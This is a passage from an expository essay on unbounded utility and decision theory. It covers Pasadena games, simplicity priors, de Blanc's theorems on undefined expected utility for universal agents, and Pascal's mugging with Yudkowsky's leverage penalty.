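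A physical law would be a better basis for assigning zero probability if we knew the right one. It would have to exclude every process whose expected gains and losses are both infinite, including processes that involve no coin or bookmaker. The limit that the universe's accelerating expansion places on resources is not certain enough, because dark energy may be changing.

The zero is also insecure because our physics is fallible. Knowledge requires truth, so a person who relies on a false law does not know that the game is impossible, and the view does not justify their zero. They would have no way of noticing this, since their observations could be exactly the same as those of someone in a world where the law holds. If they allow a one-in-a-billion chance that the law has an exception that permits a Pasadena game, the expectation is undefined again. The reply needs complete certainty, which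 physicists do not usually claim for their laws.

The rule also has odd results for everyday bets. Suppose someone knows that their train leaves at nine. If this has a probability of 1, then according to expected utility theory, they should stake everything they own on it to win a penny. One response is that people know less when more is at stake, so this person would no longer know when the train leaves once they were offered the bet. But no bet has higher stakes than a Pasadena game, so knowledge that depends on the stakes would be least secure there.

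Even if we know that no one will offer such a game, that doesn't rule out Wilkinson's settlement model. To dismiss the model in the same way, we would have to know that one of its assumptions is false, such as the assumption that settlements can keep multiplying.

### The dogmatic defence

Hájek describes the choice as a dilemma. Giving the game a positive probability is irrational in practice, because it leaves a person unable to choose a dinner, but giving it zero is irrational in theory, because the person's evidence doesn't rule the game out. "For practical purposes, I think you have to be dogmatic," he told 80,000 Hours. He added that in some cases a person need not even include such scenarios among the possibilities. So he uses the argument partly as a reason to give up regularity in everyday decisions, although in his slides he argues against regularity from examples like the dart.

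With Smithson, he proposed a compromise that represents a person's state of mind by a set of probabilities for the game instead of a single one. The set includes some positive numbers, which keep the person open-minded, and zero, which lets them act. A defender of regularity may object to any set that includes zero, and it is not obvious how the set produces a decision. If the probability is zero, pizza may be better than Chinese food, but if it is positive, the two are incomparable. The person can choose only by a rule that bases the decision on the zero, and that rule needs its own justification.

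A milder form of dogmatism gives enormous outcomes some probability, but starts with probabilities that fall steeply as the stakes rise. Halving the probability each time the stakes double is not enough, as the St Petersburg game shows. But if the probability of the k-th prize is also divided by k², the prizes' contributions to expected utility shrink in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and their total is finite.

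A steeply falling prior leaves every outcome possible, so it avoids the most obvious charge of closed-mindedness. But if the overall expectation is finite, the Pasadena game itself must still have a probability of zero.

The main objection is that dogmatists choose their probabilities to get the answer they want. People normally decide what is likely before they decide what to do, but a dogmatist lowers a probability because it would make decisions impossible. This looks like wishful thinking, since a hypothesis that causes a problem for decision theory is not thereby shown to be any less likely.

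Dogmatists can reply that everyone relies on assumptions they can't support with evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. Someone who began by treating all sequences of 100 flips as equally likely must still think the next flip has an even chance of landing tails. To learn from experience, people have to favour some patterns before they see any evidence, and they usually favour simple ones. If they may assume that the world is simple because they couldn't learn without that assumption, perhaps they may also assume that it contains no Pasadena games in order to be able to make choices.

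The comparison with learning helps the dogmatist less than it first appears to. Many different assumptions would make choice possible, so usefulness is not enough to justify adopting one over the others. Ruling out all values above 10^60 units makes every expectation finite, but so does ruling out all values above 10^100, and if the tails are heavy, the ranking of actions can depend on which cut-off is used. Choice may also be possible without dogmatism, because a person can put a bound on utility or compare actions by a rule that does not need a defined expectation. There is no comparable way to learn without a prior preference among patterns.

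### What someone must deny

To block Hájek and Smithson's argument using probability alone, a person has to assign zero probability to every game or natural process whose expected gains and expected losses are both infinite.

Even this does not guarantee that expected utility is defined, just as certainty that value has a ceiling did not when the ceiling's height was unknown. Suppose that in the coin game with an unknown maximum number of flips, the probability that the maximum is at least n flips is now 1/log₂(n + 1), which is 1/2 for 3 flips, 1/10 for 1,023 flips and 1/20 for about a million. The original Pasadena game still has probability zero, but the player's expected gains and expected losses are both infinite. To avoid this, the player must also deny that high maximums are this probable, which is a claim about how quickly probabilities fall across an endless list of hypotheses.

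## Priors that favour simple hypotheses

The usual way to spread probability over an endless list of hypotheses is to favour simple ones. But a simple hypothesis can predict an enormous outcome, because a short description can pick out an enormous number. Favouring simplicity therefore doesn't necessarily make extreme outcomes very improbable, even though a world with 10^100 happy people sounds more complicated than a world with ten. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that under a standard prior of this kind, any unbounded utility function that a computer can calculate leads to infinite or undefined expected utilities.

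### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior in 1964. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that generates its predictions. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is L bits long, the hypothesis gets a weight of 2^−L, which is the chance of producing that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. If one hypothesis needs a program ten bits longer than another's, it starts out about a thousand times less probable, and it takes ten bits of evidence to make up the difference.

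Someone who starts with this prior can learn any pattern that a computer can generate. For any such sequence of zeros and ones, they will make only a finite number of wrong predictions, as Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes two well-known problems. First, program lengths depend on the programming language. Changing the language changes them by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator attached. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, a 50-bit program becomes at most 1,050 bits long. Second, no computer can calculate the prior exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every hypothesis.

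### Short programs for enormous numbers

In *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits*, Tromp (2026) measures program lengths in a minimal language that has no built-in numbers or arithmetic. Under its encoding rules, a tower of n twos, such as 2^(2^2) for n = 3, takes 4n + 18 bits. Each extra layer adds 4 bits to the program and so divides its prior weight by 16.

| Twos in the tower | Program length in bits | Number | Weight × number |
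|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 16 | 1 in 67 million |
| 4 | 34 | 65,536 | 1 in 262,144 |
| 5 | 38 | 2^65,536 | 2^65,498 |
| 6 | 42 | 2^(2^65,536) | 2^(2^65,536 − 42) |

A hypothesis also has to describe a world that contains that number of valuable things, such as happy lives. If this takes another billion bits, every product in the last column shrinks by a factor of 2^1,000,000,000. The product for the five-layer tower becomes negligible, but the one for the six-layer tower is barely affected. Adding a few more layers can offset a description of any length.

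The probability falls only sixteenfold when the value rises from N to 2^N, so this tail is heavier than any power law. Other programs can reach large numbers faster than towers do. Tromp gives a 49-bit program whose output exceeds Graham's number, which no tower of manageable height comes close to. The program's weight is about one in 563 trillion.

The choice of language does not remove the problem, because every general-purpose language has short programs for towers, and switching languages changes their weights by at most a constant factor. The probability of a particular enormous outcome is still partly a matter of convention, since, as Tromp points out, someone could invent a language in which the one-bit program "0" produces any number they like.

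Eliezer Yudkowsky drew attention to this in the 2007 essay *Pascal's Mugging*. His example uses Donald Knuth's arrow notation, in which 3↑↑3 is a tower of three threes, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes. A simple program can compute 3↑↑↑3, so the prior probability of a threat to that many people can be far larger than 1/(3↑↑↑3).

### De Blanc's theorem

A steeper penalty on long programs would solve the problem with towers. For example, dividing the weight of each n-layer tower by the tower's value would make their total contribution finite. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, shows that no penalty a computer can calculate from a program's text is steep enough for all programs.

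He models the world as a function that takes a whole number, representing the agent's action, and returns a whole number. The agent knows the outputs for the finitely many inputs it has tried and wants to evaluate an untried input, k. Its hypotheses include every computable function that has an output for every input and agrees with the known outputs. To find the expected utility of k, the agent multiplies the utility of the output each hypothesis predicts for k by that hypothesis's probability, then adds up the results.

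The theorem has two conditions, which use a numbered list of all programs:

- A computable function of a program's number gives a positive lower limit on the probability of the hypothesis that the program represents.
- The size of the utility, |U|, is always at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit.

The universal prior meets the first condition even though nobody can calculate it. If a program for a hypothesis has length L, which a computer can measure, the hypothesis has a weight of at least 2^−L, because its shortest program cannot be longer than L. Any unbounded utility function that a computer can calculate meets the second condition.

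The proof uses a function B, where B(x) is the largest output that any of the first x programs produces on the input k, ignoring programs that never finish. De Blanc compares B to the busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The nth busy beaver number is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, can take before halting if it has n internal states and starts with a blank tape. Quanta Magazine (2025) gives the first five as 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, the last of which was not settled until 2024. The sixth is larger than a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is another tower of twos, whose height is a tower of ten twos.

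For every computable function f, B(x) exceeds f(x) for infinitely many x. Suppose instead that it did so for only finitely many. Adding a large enough constant to f would then give a computable function F that was greater than B everywhere. By the recursion theorem, a program can use its own position in the list, so some program, with number m, calculates F(m) and outputs it. This program is one of the first m, so B(m) must be at least F(m), which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

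De Blanc then turns each program n into a hypothesis about the world, G(n). G(n) gives the known results for inputs the agent has already tried. For any other input, it runs program n on k, then searches for an output whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the result. A computer can write G(n)'s code without knowing whether program n ever finishes, so it can calculate the lower limit on G(n)'s probability.

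Let q(x) be 1 divided by the smallest of these limits for the first x programs, rounded up. This function is computable, so B(x) exceeds it for infinitely many values of x. For each such x, consider the hypothesis built from the program among the first x whose output is B(x). That hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/q(x), and the utility it predicts has a size of at least B(x), which is more than q(x). Its contribution to the expected utility therefore has a size of at least 1.

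Because B(x) grows without limit, infinitely many hypotheses make contributions this large, so the sum cannot converge. De Blanc calls the expected utility undefined in every such case. If utility is never negative, the expected utility is more precisely plus infinity.

### After any finite set of observations

The proof works however many inputs the agent has tried, because the hypotheses that cause the trouble each contain a table of all the known results. They therefore fit the data perfectly and differ from ordinary expectations only for untried inputs.

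Storing the data lengthens these hypotheses by only a finite amount. If the agent has a gigabyte of records, the table takes at most about 8 billion bits and lowers the weight of each hypothesis by a factor of at most about 2^8,000,000,000. A tower of six twos more than offsets this reduction. Another gigabyte of records rules out every hypothesis that predicted it wrongly, but each of these has a similar hypothesis with a longer table that predicted it correctly.

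These hypotheses are contrived. A reader on the discussion forum LessWrong compared them to the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on 21 October 2011. A simplicity prior makes such exceptions very improbable, but the theorem requires only that their probability is not zero, and it isn't under this prior.

### Repeated interaction

An agent usually acts many times and learns as it goes. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to this case. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a perception, which can depend on all the actions so far. The agent evaluates policies, which are rules for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Its utility function assigns a value to each infinite sequence of perceptions.

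The condition on the prior is the same as before. The condition on utility is now that a program can sometimes work out, from a finite beginning of the sequence, a minimum utility that holds whatever follows, and that there is no limit to how high these minimums can be. The expected utility of every policy is then either plus infinity or undefined. If a program can sometimes work out maximum utilities in the same way, and there is no limit to how low these can be, expected utility is either minus infinity or undefined. If both conditions on utility hold, it is undefined, because it cannot be both plus infinity and minus infinity.

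In the proof, de Blanc constructs environments that each produce a fixed sequence of perceptions with an enormous utility, whatever the agent does. Each environment therefore contributes the same amount to the expected utility of every policy that fits the agent's past actions. Together, these environments make all expected utilities infinite or undefined without giving the agent any reason to prefer one policy to another.

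### Utility over perceptions

De Blanc says the most questionable assumption in the 2009 paper may be that utility depends only on perceptions. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves. The assumption makes the proof much easier, since a short program can play back any simple sequence of perceptions. If utility depended on what really exists, a program would have to create a valuable world, not just a convincing picture of one. De Blanc writes that whether expected utility is finite would then depend on the utility function.

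A LessWrong reader replied that it makes little difference whether utility is defined over worlds or over perceptions. An agent learns what exists only through its perceptions, so a utility function over worlds can be converted into one over perceptions by averaging the utility of the worlds that fit each sequence of perceptions. However, these averages may be infinite, bounded or impossible to compute, so the theorem does not automatically apply to the converted function.

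Kokotajlo gives an informal version of the argument that does not rely on perceptions. He considers hypotheses in which a magic genie creates an outcome whose value equals the output of some program X. Each hypothesis is only slightly more complex than X, because the part about the genie is always the same. If we order the programs by increasing complexity, the highest values grow like the busy beaver numbers, while the probabilities shrink at some computable rate. The values therefore grow faster than the probabilities shrink.

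A genie may care what people do, unlike the environments in de Blanc's proof. Kokotajlo adds that some genies might reward a particular action, and that decisions would then depend mainly on which actions hypothetical genies were most likely to reward.

An undated draft, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, replaces the genie with a program that runs the universe. The program stores everything the agent has observed and then simulates a long happy life m↑↑↑m times. Its length is a large constant plus roughly log₂ m bits to specify m, so its prior probability is roughly proportional to 1/m. Increasing m from 2 to 3 lowers the probability by a third but raises the number of lives from 4 to an exponential tower of 7.6 trillion threes.

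This version assumes that the universe could be a running program, that simulated lives have value, and that a thousand identical lives are worth a thousand times as much as one. Someone who rejects one of these assumptions can reject this version, but to avoid the general problem they would have to show that no other family of short programs describes worlds of rapidly increasing value.

### An attempted counterexample

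In 2011, a LessWrong post called *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* described an agent with an unbounded utility function and a finite expected utility. The agent considers an endless list of possible worlds and gives the i-th one a probability of 3/4^i. Utility equals the world's output, which is at most 2^i in the i-th world whatever the agent does. Each world therefore contributes at most 3/2^i, so the expected utility is at most 3.

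The arithmetic is correct, but the example violates the condition that every computable function that fits the data must have a positive probability. The post's author assumed that he could choose which worlds were consistent with the agent's observations. Another reader described a function that matches the fourth world on every input the agent has tried but differs from it everywhere else. That function also fits the data, but the author's list omitted it. He accepted the objection.

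The example shows that a smaller set of hypotheses can keep the expectation finite. Here, the probability falls to a quarter each time the largest possible output doubles, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 2.

### Ways to avoid the theorem

De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution, since it guarantees a finite expectation with any prior. He also mentions unbounded utility functions that no computer can calculate, such as the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's perceptions. This length grows very slowly, because a short program can generate even a number as large as a tower of twos.

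That example works with the sample prior in de Blanc's paper, which gives the i-th program a weight of 2^−i, but it fails with the universal prior. A good code can describe a whole number n in about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, so n has a weight of about 1/(n (log₂ n)²). Multiplying this weight by the length of the description gives about 1/(n log₂ n), and the sum of these terms over all n is infinite.

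Utility has to grow even more slowly to have a finite expectation under the universal prior. One function that grows slowly enough counts how many busy beaver numbers an outcome has reached. A hundred happy lives would have a utility of 3, because 100 is between the third busy beaver number, 21, and the fourth, 107. Eight billion lives and 10^58 lives would both have a utility of 5. This function has no upper limit, but it is as timid as a bounded one for any future that physicists can describe in detail.

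Another option is to leave out some of the computable hypotheses. Neth explains that any prior a computer can calculate already does this, because it must give zero probability to some computable sequence. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to such a prior, but the expectation can still be infinite. For example, an agent might consider only towers of twos and give a tower of n layers a probability of 15/16^n. These probabilities are easy to calculate and add up to 1. The expected number of layers is modest, but the expected value of the tower is infinite. To make the expectation finite, the agent has to leave out hypotheses, or give them much less weight, because of the values they predict.

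A reader of the LessWrong post suggested the second approach, dividing the probability of each hypothesis by the utility it predicts. The author replied that the probabilities might not add up to 1, but rescaling them would fix that. Another reader raised a more important problem. Finding the utility means running the program, and some programs never finish, so no computer could calculate this penalty for every program.

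Despite this difficulty, a prior can give every action a finite expected utility. One such prior covers only the programs that give an output for every input. Program n gets a weight of 2^−n / (1 + M_n), where M_n is the largest absolute value of utility among its outputs for the inputs up to n, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. For any action k, each program from the k-th onward contributes at most a constant times 2^−n in absolute value, and the earlier programs contribute a finite total, so the expected utility is finite.

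This prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, so doing that does not by itself make expected utility infinite or undefined. The prior violates only the theorem's requirement of a computable lower bound. One LessWrong reader called this requirement a "weird constraint" and thought it made the theorem easy to oversell. But the requirement is natural for a prior based on simplicity alone, because simplicity does not depend on how much anyone values the outcome.

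Penalizing utility directly is awkward because two people with the same evidence but different values would disagree about which world they are probably in, and the one who cared more about an outcome would think it less likely. A leverage penalty, which lowers a hypothesis's prior in proportion to how many others one person could affect if it were true, needs a separate justification.

Yudkowsky considers penalizing programs that need a lot of time or memory. A program that simulates lives one at a time takes at least one step per life, so dividing its weight by its running time would cancel the growth in value. He calls this a hack and doubts that explanations are really less likely because they need more computation. The same penalty would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since that takes less memory to compute. The penalty is also too weak if utility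 depends on perceptions. A program can display a number with a million digits in roughly a million steps, and an agent that valued the number itself would gain far more than the factor of a million that the penalty removes.

### Universal agents with other goals

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an ideal agent. It uses a version of the universal prior over environments and chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward. In the standard model, rewards come from a limited range and later ones count for less, so the total is bounded. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends the model to agents that value other features of their history.

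Some programs stop producing perceptions, so the probabilities of all the possible next perceptions can add up to less than 1. Many researchers treat the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next, and they study a rule that assumes the worst possible continuation.

The choice can change which action is best. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is an even chance that the environment stops before giving the reward. A reward in cycle t has weight 1/2^t. If stopping means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3, and always taking the safe one is worth 1. If stopping means ignorance, and the smallest possible reward is 1, the worst continuation gives 1 per cycle. The risky policy is then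 worth 4/3, more than the safe one.

Wyeth and Hutter assume that the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions in each cycle, and that its utility function is nonnegative and continuous. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history determines the history's utility to within any chosen margin. Under these assumptions, they prove that an optimal policy exists. They also prove that, under the worst-case rule, a computer can approximate the value of the best policy from below if it can approximate the utility function and the agent's beliefs in the same way.

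Continuity is needed because even a bounded utility function can leave an agent without a best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it in cycle t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing it one cycle later is always better, but never pressing it is worth nothing.

These assumptions exclude every unbounded utility function. If utility had no upper limit, at least one of the finitely many possible first cycles would have continuations whose utilities have no upper limit. The same would be true of at least one possible second cycle after it, and so on. Choosing such a cycle at every step gives an endless history, and after any finite part of it, the possible continuations still have utilities with no upper limit. Utility cannot be continuous at that history, because no finite beginning of it limits utility to a finite range.

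For example, suppose an agent's utility is the number of cycles before it first sees a red light, or zero if it never sees one. This function is unbounded and not continuous at the history in which the light never appears, so Wyeth and Hutter's results do not cover it. De Blanc's 2009 theorem does, because the first red light determines the utility and can come arbitrarily late. Since the utility is never negative, every policy has an expected utility of plus infinity.

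## How much evidence a single enormous claim needs

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about a stranger who asks for five dollars and promises an enormous benefit in return. In one version, he says he will use magic powers from outside our universe to save N lives. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's original, *Pascal's Mugging*, the stranger instead threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, an enormous number. Unlike Pascal's wager, the mugging involves only finite stakes. Almost everyone would keep the five dollars, but expected utility theory can recommend paying if N is large enough.

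A person who values every life equally would compare how many lives each choice saves on average. If the stranger would save N lives with probability p, paying him saves p × N lives on average. At Kokotajlo's figure of $7,000 per life, five dollars spent on malaria nets saves about 1/1,400 of a life. Refusing the stranger is therefore better only if p is below 1/(1,400 × N). When N is enormous, the factor of 1,400 hardly matters, so the limit is roughly 1/N.

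Some readers of the essay thought they could ignore the promise, because the stranger might just as well do the opposite of what he says. This argument works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. Suppose paying has a 10^−50 chance of saving 10^100 lives and a 1 percent smaller chance of ending 10^100 lives. The chances differ by 10^−52, so paying saves a net 10^48 lives in expectation. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal’s Muggle*, adds that even if the two chances were equal beforehand, hearing the stranger say "save" would make one slightly more likely than the other.

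In Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger who forgot his gun offers to take Blaise Pascal's wallet and return a multiple of its contents the next day. Pascal gives him one chance in 1,000 of paying back ten times the money, and a much lower chance of paying back 2,000 times. The mugger then claims magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. The mugger promises 10^18 happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. The offer now has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal pays. He had at first protected himself by lowering the probability as the promise grew, but he lost that protection when he committed to a single probability before hearing the promise.

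Yudkowsky is concerned with numbers like a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100). He does not think that numbers like 10^18 cause the real difficulty, because he would give a random stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of having such powers.

### Counting the bits

A claim with a prior probability of 1/N needs about log₂ N bits of evidence to reach even odds.

| Lives promised (N) | Bits needed | What could supply them |
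|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 30 | a record of 30 coin flips |
| 10^100 (a googol) | 332 | a record of 332 coin flips |
| 10^(10^100) (a googolplex) | 3.3 × 10^100 | more than 10^83 lifetimes of perception |

A few hundred bits of evidence are easy to get. Someone who flips a coin 332 times and writes down the results can be confident of a sequence that had a prior probability of about one in a googol. At five seconds a flip, this takes less than half an hour. The record is strong evidence because it would almost certainly be different if the coin had landed differently.

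A stranger's promise is much weaker evidence, because a liar can name any number. If one lying stranger in a thousand would promise exactly a googol lives, hearing that promise raises the odds that it is true by a factor of at most a thousand, or 10 bits. The remaining 322 bits would have to come from other evidence.

No human experience would provide enough evidence for a claim involving a googolplex. *Pascal's Muggle* assumes that a person takes in about a million binary digits a second, or 3 × 10^15 in a century, and that each digit has at least one chance in a trillion of being wrong. Each digit can therefore shift the odds by a factor of at most a trillion, or about 40 bits, so a century of experience provides at most about 1.3 × 10^17 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky uses a looser limit, a total shift of 10^(10^26) to 1, but that is still only about 3 × 10^26 bits.

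A prior that favours simple hypotheses can justify a low enough probability for a promise of a googol but not for a promise of a googolplex. It gives the claim a probability below one in a googol if the shortest program for it is longer than 332 bits, and a world with magic powers may well take that many to describe. For a probability below one in a googolplex, the program would have to be longer than 3.3 × 10^100 bits, but a short program can compute a googolplex, so the size of the promise adds very little to the length.

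### Certainty and infinite evidence

People sometimes say that certainty requires infinite evidence. If you start from even odds, n bits of evidence for a claim leave a 1 in (2^n + 1) chance that it is false. That chance is about one in a thousand after 10 bits, one in a million after 20 and one in a googol after 332. Each further bit roughly halves it, but no finite number of bits reduces it to zero.

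No finite amount of evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, which was David Lewis's argument for regularity. This holds even for the dart thrown at a line from 0 to 1, where each point has zero probability and yet someone could measure where the dart landed. A measurement to n binary digits supplies n bits of evidence and narrows the position to an interval of width 1/2^n, but each exact point in that interval still has zero probability. Raising it above zero would take infinitely many digits.

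For a human being, a probability of one in a googolplex is nearly as hard to raise with evidence as a probability of zero, and Yudkowsky writes that the two work "pretty much the same way". But they can lead to different decisions. Zero times any number of lives is zero, so someone who assigns zero can disregard any promise, however large. Someone who assigns a fixed probability of one in a googolplex can disregard a promise of a googol lives, but not a promise of 10^(10^101). To be safe against every promise without using zero, a person has to keep lowering the probability as the number of lives promised rises.

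### The leverage penalty

A probability that always stays below 1/N needs a better justification than the wish to keep five dollars. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, the economist Robin Hanson suggested assuming that the fate of so many people has little to do with what a random person claims to be able to do. He thought this more promising than other readers' proposal to treat harm to so many people as improbable. Yudkowsky developed Hanson's suggestion into the leverage penalty, which lowers a hypothesis's prior in proportion to the number of other people one person could affect if it were true.

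The justification is a counting argument. Suppose at most one person controls each person's fate. In a world of a billion people, one person could then control the fate of all billion, or a thousand people could each control the fate of a million. But a million people could not each control the fate of a million, because that would require a trillion fates. In general, a randomly chosen person has at most one chance in M of controlling M or more fates. *Pascal's Muggle* relaxes the assumption. If up to ten people can share responsibility for an event, and up to ten events can settle each person's fate, the limit rises to 100 chances in M. When M is a googolplex, a factor of 100 makes no practical difference.

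The penalty still allows people to believe that they can affect a very large future. Yudkowsky considers a future with 10^80 centuries of life whose fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those influential humans at about 10^−68, which 226 bits of evidence can overcome. A person can get that much evidence by looking around a room, because hardly any of the 10^80 centuries would contain an experience like that.

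This assumes things are as they seem. There might instead be 10^20 simulations of early humans for every real one. The average stake per person would then fall from about 10^69 centuries of life to about 10^49, which is still enormous.

The leverage penalty alone does not justify turning the stranger away. If the probability is exactly 1/N, paying five dollars saves one life on average, which is 1,400 times as good as buying malaria nets. Yudkowsky imagines someone who accepts this reasoning and bargains the stranger down to a penny for N/500 lives. He therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. An extra 11 bits of complexity would make refusal the better choice, and describing a world with magic powers surely takes more than that.

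### Whom the penalty counts

Readers of *Pascal's Mugging* soon found promises and threats that the counting argument does not cover. One threat is to create an astronomical number of pigs on a factory farm. A person who knows they are human cannot be one of the pigs, so the number of pigs does not make it less likely that they are the one in control. Another reader imagined a single giant mind whose death would matter as much as the deaths of N people. The penalty cancels the stakes only if the things that matter morally are also the things a person might have turned out to be.

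Yudkowsky's later version counts every element of the world that can affect others, whether or not it is a person. This covers the pigs, and the giant mind if it has enough parts, but it does not obviously cover one small mind that suffers N times as intensely as a human.

The stranger could also say that the N people know they are powerless, so anyone who receives the offer would know they are not one of the N. A reader pointed out that a simplicity prior gives this scenario a probability above 1/2^(10^50), which is far too high to keep the expected benefit small. Yudkowsky had already replied that nearly all minds in worlds of this kind are powerless, whatever they know. But a simplicity prior assigns a probability to each scenario separately, without accounting for that. The leverage penalty is therefore an additional assumption, and the reader thought that anyone who adopted it would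 also have to accept the Doomsday Argument.

*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* derives a low probability for the stranger's claim without counting people. It assumes we know nothing about the size n of the stranger's world, which suggests a prior proportional to 1/n. It then argues that a world of size n could simulate universes of about n different sizes, so the chance that it simulates one of exactly our size is also about 1/n. Multiplying the two gives a probability proportional to 1/n². The expected value of a promise to save n lives is then about n × 1/n² = 1/n, which falls as the promise gets larger.

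The post also argues that a world with n parts has a complexity of about n, because a computer would need that much memory to simulate it. This argument confuses memory with program length, and a simplicity prior penalizes only program length.

### Pascal's Muggle

In *Pascal's Muggle*, the stranger responds to a refusal by opening a hole in the sky, which other people in the street also see. The person who refused now believes that the stranger may be running the world as a computer simulation, but still doesn't believe that he will save a googolplex lives. The person gave that claim a prior probability of one in a googolplex, and the stranger cannot show them enough evidence to overcome it, even by rearranging the planets. Yudkowsky calls such a person Pascal's Muggle.

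In a second story, the Muggle is a physicist. A colleague has found simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data. If the equations are right, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. Anyone alive today would have at least a ten-trillionth of the influence over whether those people exist, so the Muggle rejects the equations.

The second story is the more serious objection, because physicists learn about the universe from this kind of evidence. The Muggle would rule out drawing usable energy from dark energy without making any observations, only because it would give people too much influence.

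Strictly, the leverage penalty applies to the combination of a vast future and a person placed early enough to influence it. A physicist could still accept the equations and conclude that they are not really living before that future, perhaps because they are in a simulation of the distant past. Yudkowsky says that anyone who accepts the penalty must either believe that only one being in a googolplex has experiences like theirs, or stop taking their situation at face value. Many people would find that as hard to accept as rejecting good equations.

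### Paying without believing

A Muggle who follows Bayes' rule will pay the stranger once the sky opens. Suppose the stranger promises to save N lives, and the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. The probability of his claim rises from 1/N to 10^9/N, which is still minute, but the expected benefit of paying him rises from one life to a billion. The size of N makes no difference because it cancels out. The Muggle's behaviour therefore depends on the strength of the evidence, even though their belief barely changes.

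Yudkowsky thinks this is better than ignoring the hole in the sky, but he finds the reasoning suspicious. The person hands over five dollars while still almost certain that the stranger is lying.

He says he would instead conclude that his prior had been wrong. People cannot work out everything that follows from their assumptions, so a figure like one in a googolplex is itself a fallible estimate. For example, someone might give a theorem a 50 percent chance of following from a set of axioms, then raise the figure to 91 percent after seeing an intermediate step that makes the proof obvious, because they now understand the same axioms better. Someone with well-calibrated probabilities should almost never see ten-billion-to-one evidence for a claim to which they gave a probability of 10^−100. If they seem to see it, they should question both the evidence and the prior.

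This advice is sensible, but it leaves the new prior unspecified. If that prior still falls in proportion to 1/N, the person is a Muggle again; otherwise, a large enough promise will dominate all their decisions from then on. Yudkowsky calls the problem wide open.

He also warns against trusting the prior while explaining away all the evidence. Someone who thinks they have an unusual chance to do good might dismiss every sign of it, reasoning that deluded people see such signs too. No evidence could then overcome even a prior of one in a million.

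Another way to avoid the conflict with evidence is to lower the value of the lives instead of the probability. Wei Dai, a reader of the 2007 essay, suggested giving each person a moral weight that is smaller the more information it takes to pick them out. Picking out one person among N takes about log₂ N bits, so each would have a weight of about 1/N, and all N together about 1. A person could then fully believe in a googolplex lives without letting them dominate every decision. Yudkowsky asked whether his life would become more valuable if he put a huge arrow in orbit pointing at him. Wei Dai agreed that this was a serious problem, although the arrow would also raise the value of everyone near him.

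### Whether evidence can be improbable enough

*Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* says that the Muggle objection misapplies probability theory. Bayes' rule can be written as

posterior = prior × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (overall probability of the evidence).

A prior of 1/N can therefore rise to nearly 1 if the overall probability of the evidence is also about 1/N. The post gives the example of a device that picks a whole number at random from 0 to N. Any particular result, such as 7, has a probability of about 1/N, but someone who sees a 7 will believe the device picked 7. The capacity of our senses does not prevent this, because what we see in a single glance can have an arbitrarily low prior probability.

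The formula is correct, but a reader objected that no experience can have a low enough overall probability. Some hypotheses, such as random noise in the senses, give every possible experience at least a small chance. Suppose there is one chance in a trillion that a person's senses are producing pure noise, and that an experience contains 10^12 binary digits. Noise would produce exactly that experience with probability 1/2^(10^12), or about 10^(−3 × 10^11), so the experience's overall probability is at least a trillionth of this. It can therefore raise the probability of the stranger's claim by a factor of at most about 10^(3 × 10^11), but a googolplex requires a factor of about 10^(10^100).

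The same objection applies to the device. If N is a googolplex, nearly all the numbers it could pick have about a googol digits, too many for anyone to read. Someone who saw a 7 should therefore conclude that the device was broken or that they had misunderstood it.

The post's author replied that noise gives a person no reason to do one thing rather than another, so less probable hypotheses can still determine what the person should do. That is true of pure noise, but the person might also be dreaming or the victim of a clever trick, and if it is a trick, paying costs them five dollars. The reply also supports only the conclusion that the person should pay, which Yudkowsky had already reached. It does not show that the person could come to believe the stranger.

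### The argument from hypothetical updates

Kokotajlo uses an imagined adventure to argue that the prior cannot be as low as 1/N. The stranger takes someone through a portal, and they spend several days exploring other dimensions. Afterwards, the person thinks it more likely that the stranger is telling the truth than that they are a Boltzmann brain. This is a mind, complete with false memories, that forms by chance from the random motion of particles. If T is the stranger's claim, B is the Boltzmann-brain hypothesis and E is the experience of the adventure, Bayes' rule implies that

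P(T) × P(E if T) > P(B) × P(E if B).

P(E if T) is at most 1, so the prior probability of the stranger's claim, P(T), must have been greater than P(B) × P(E if B).

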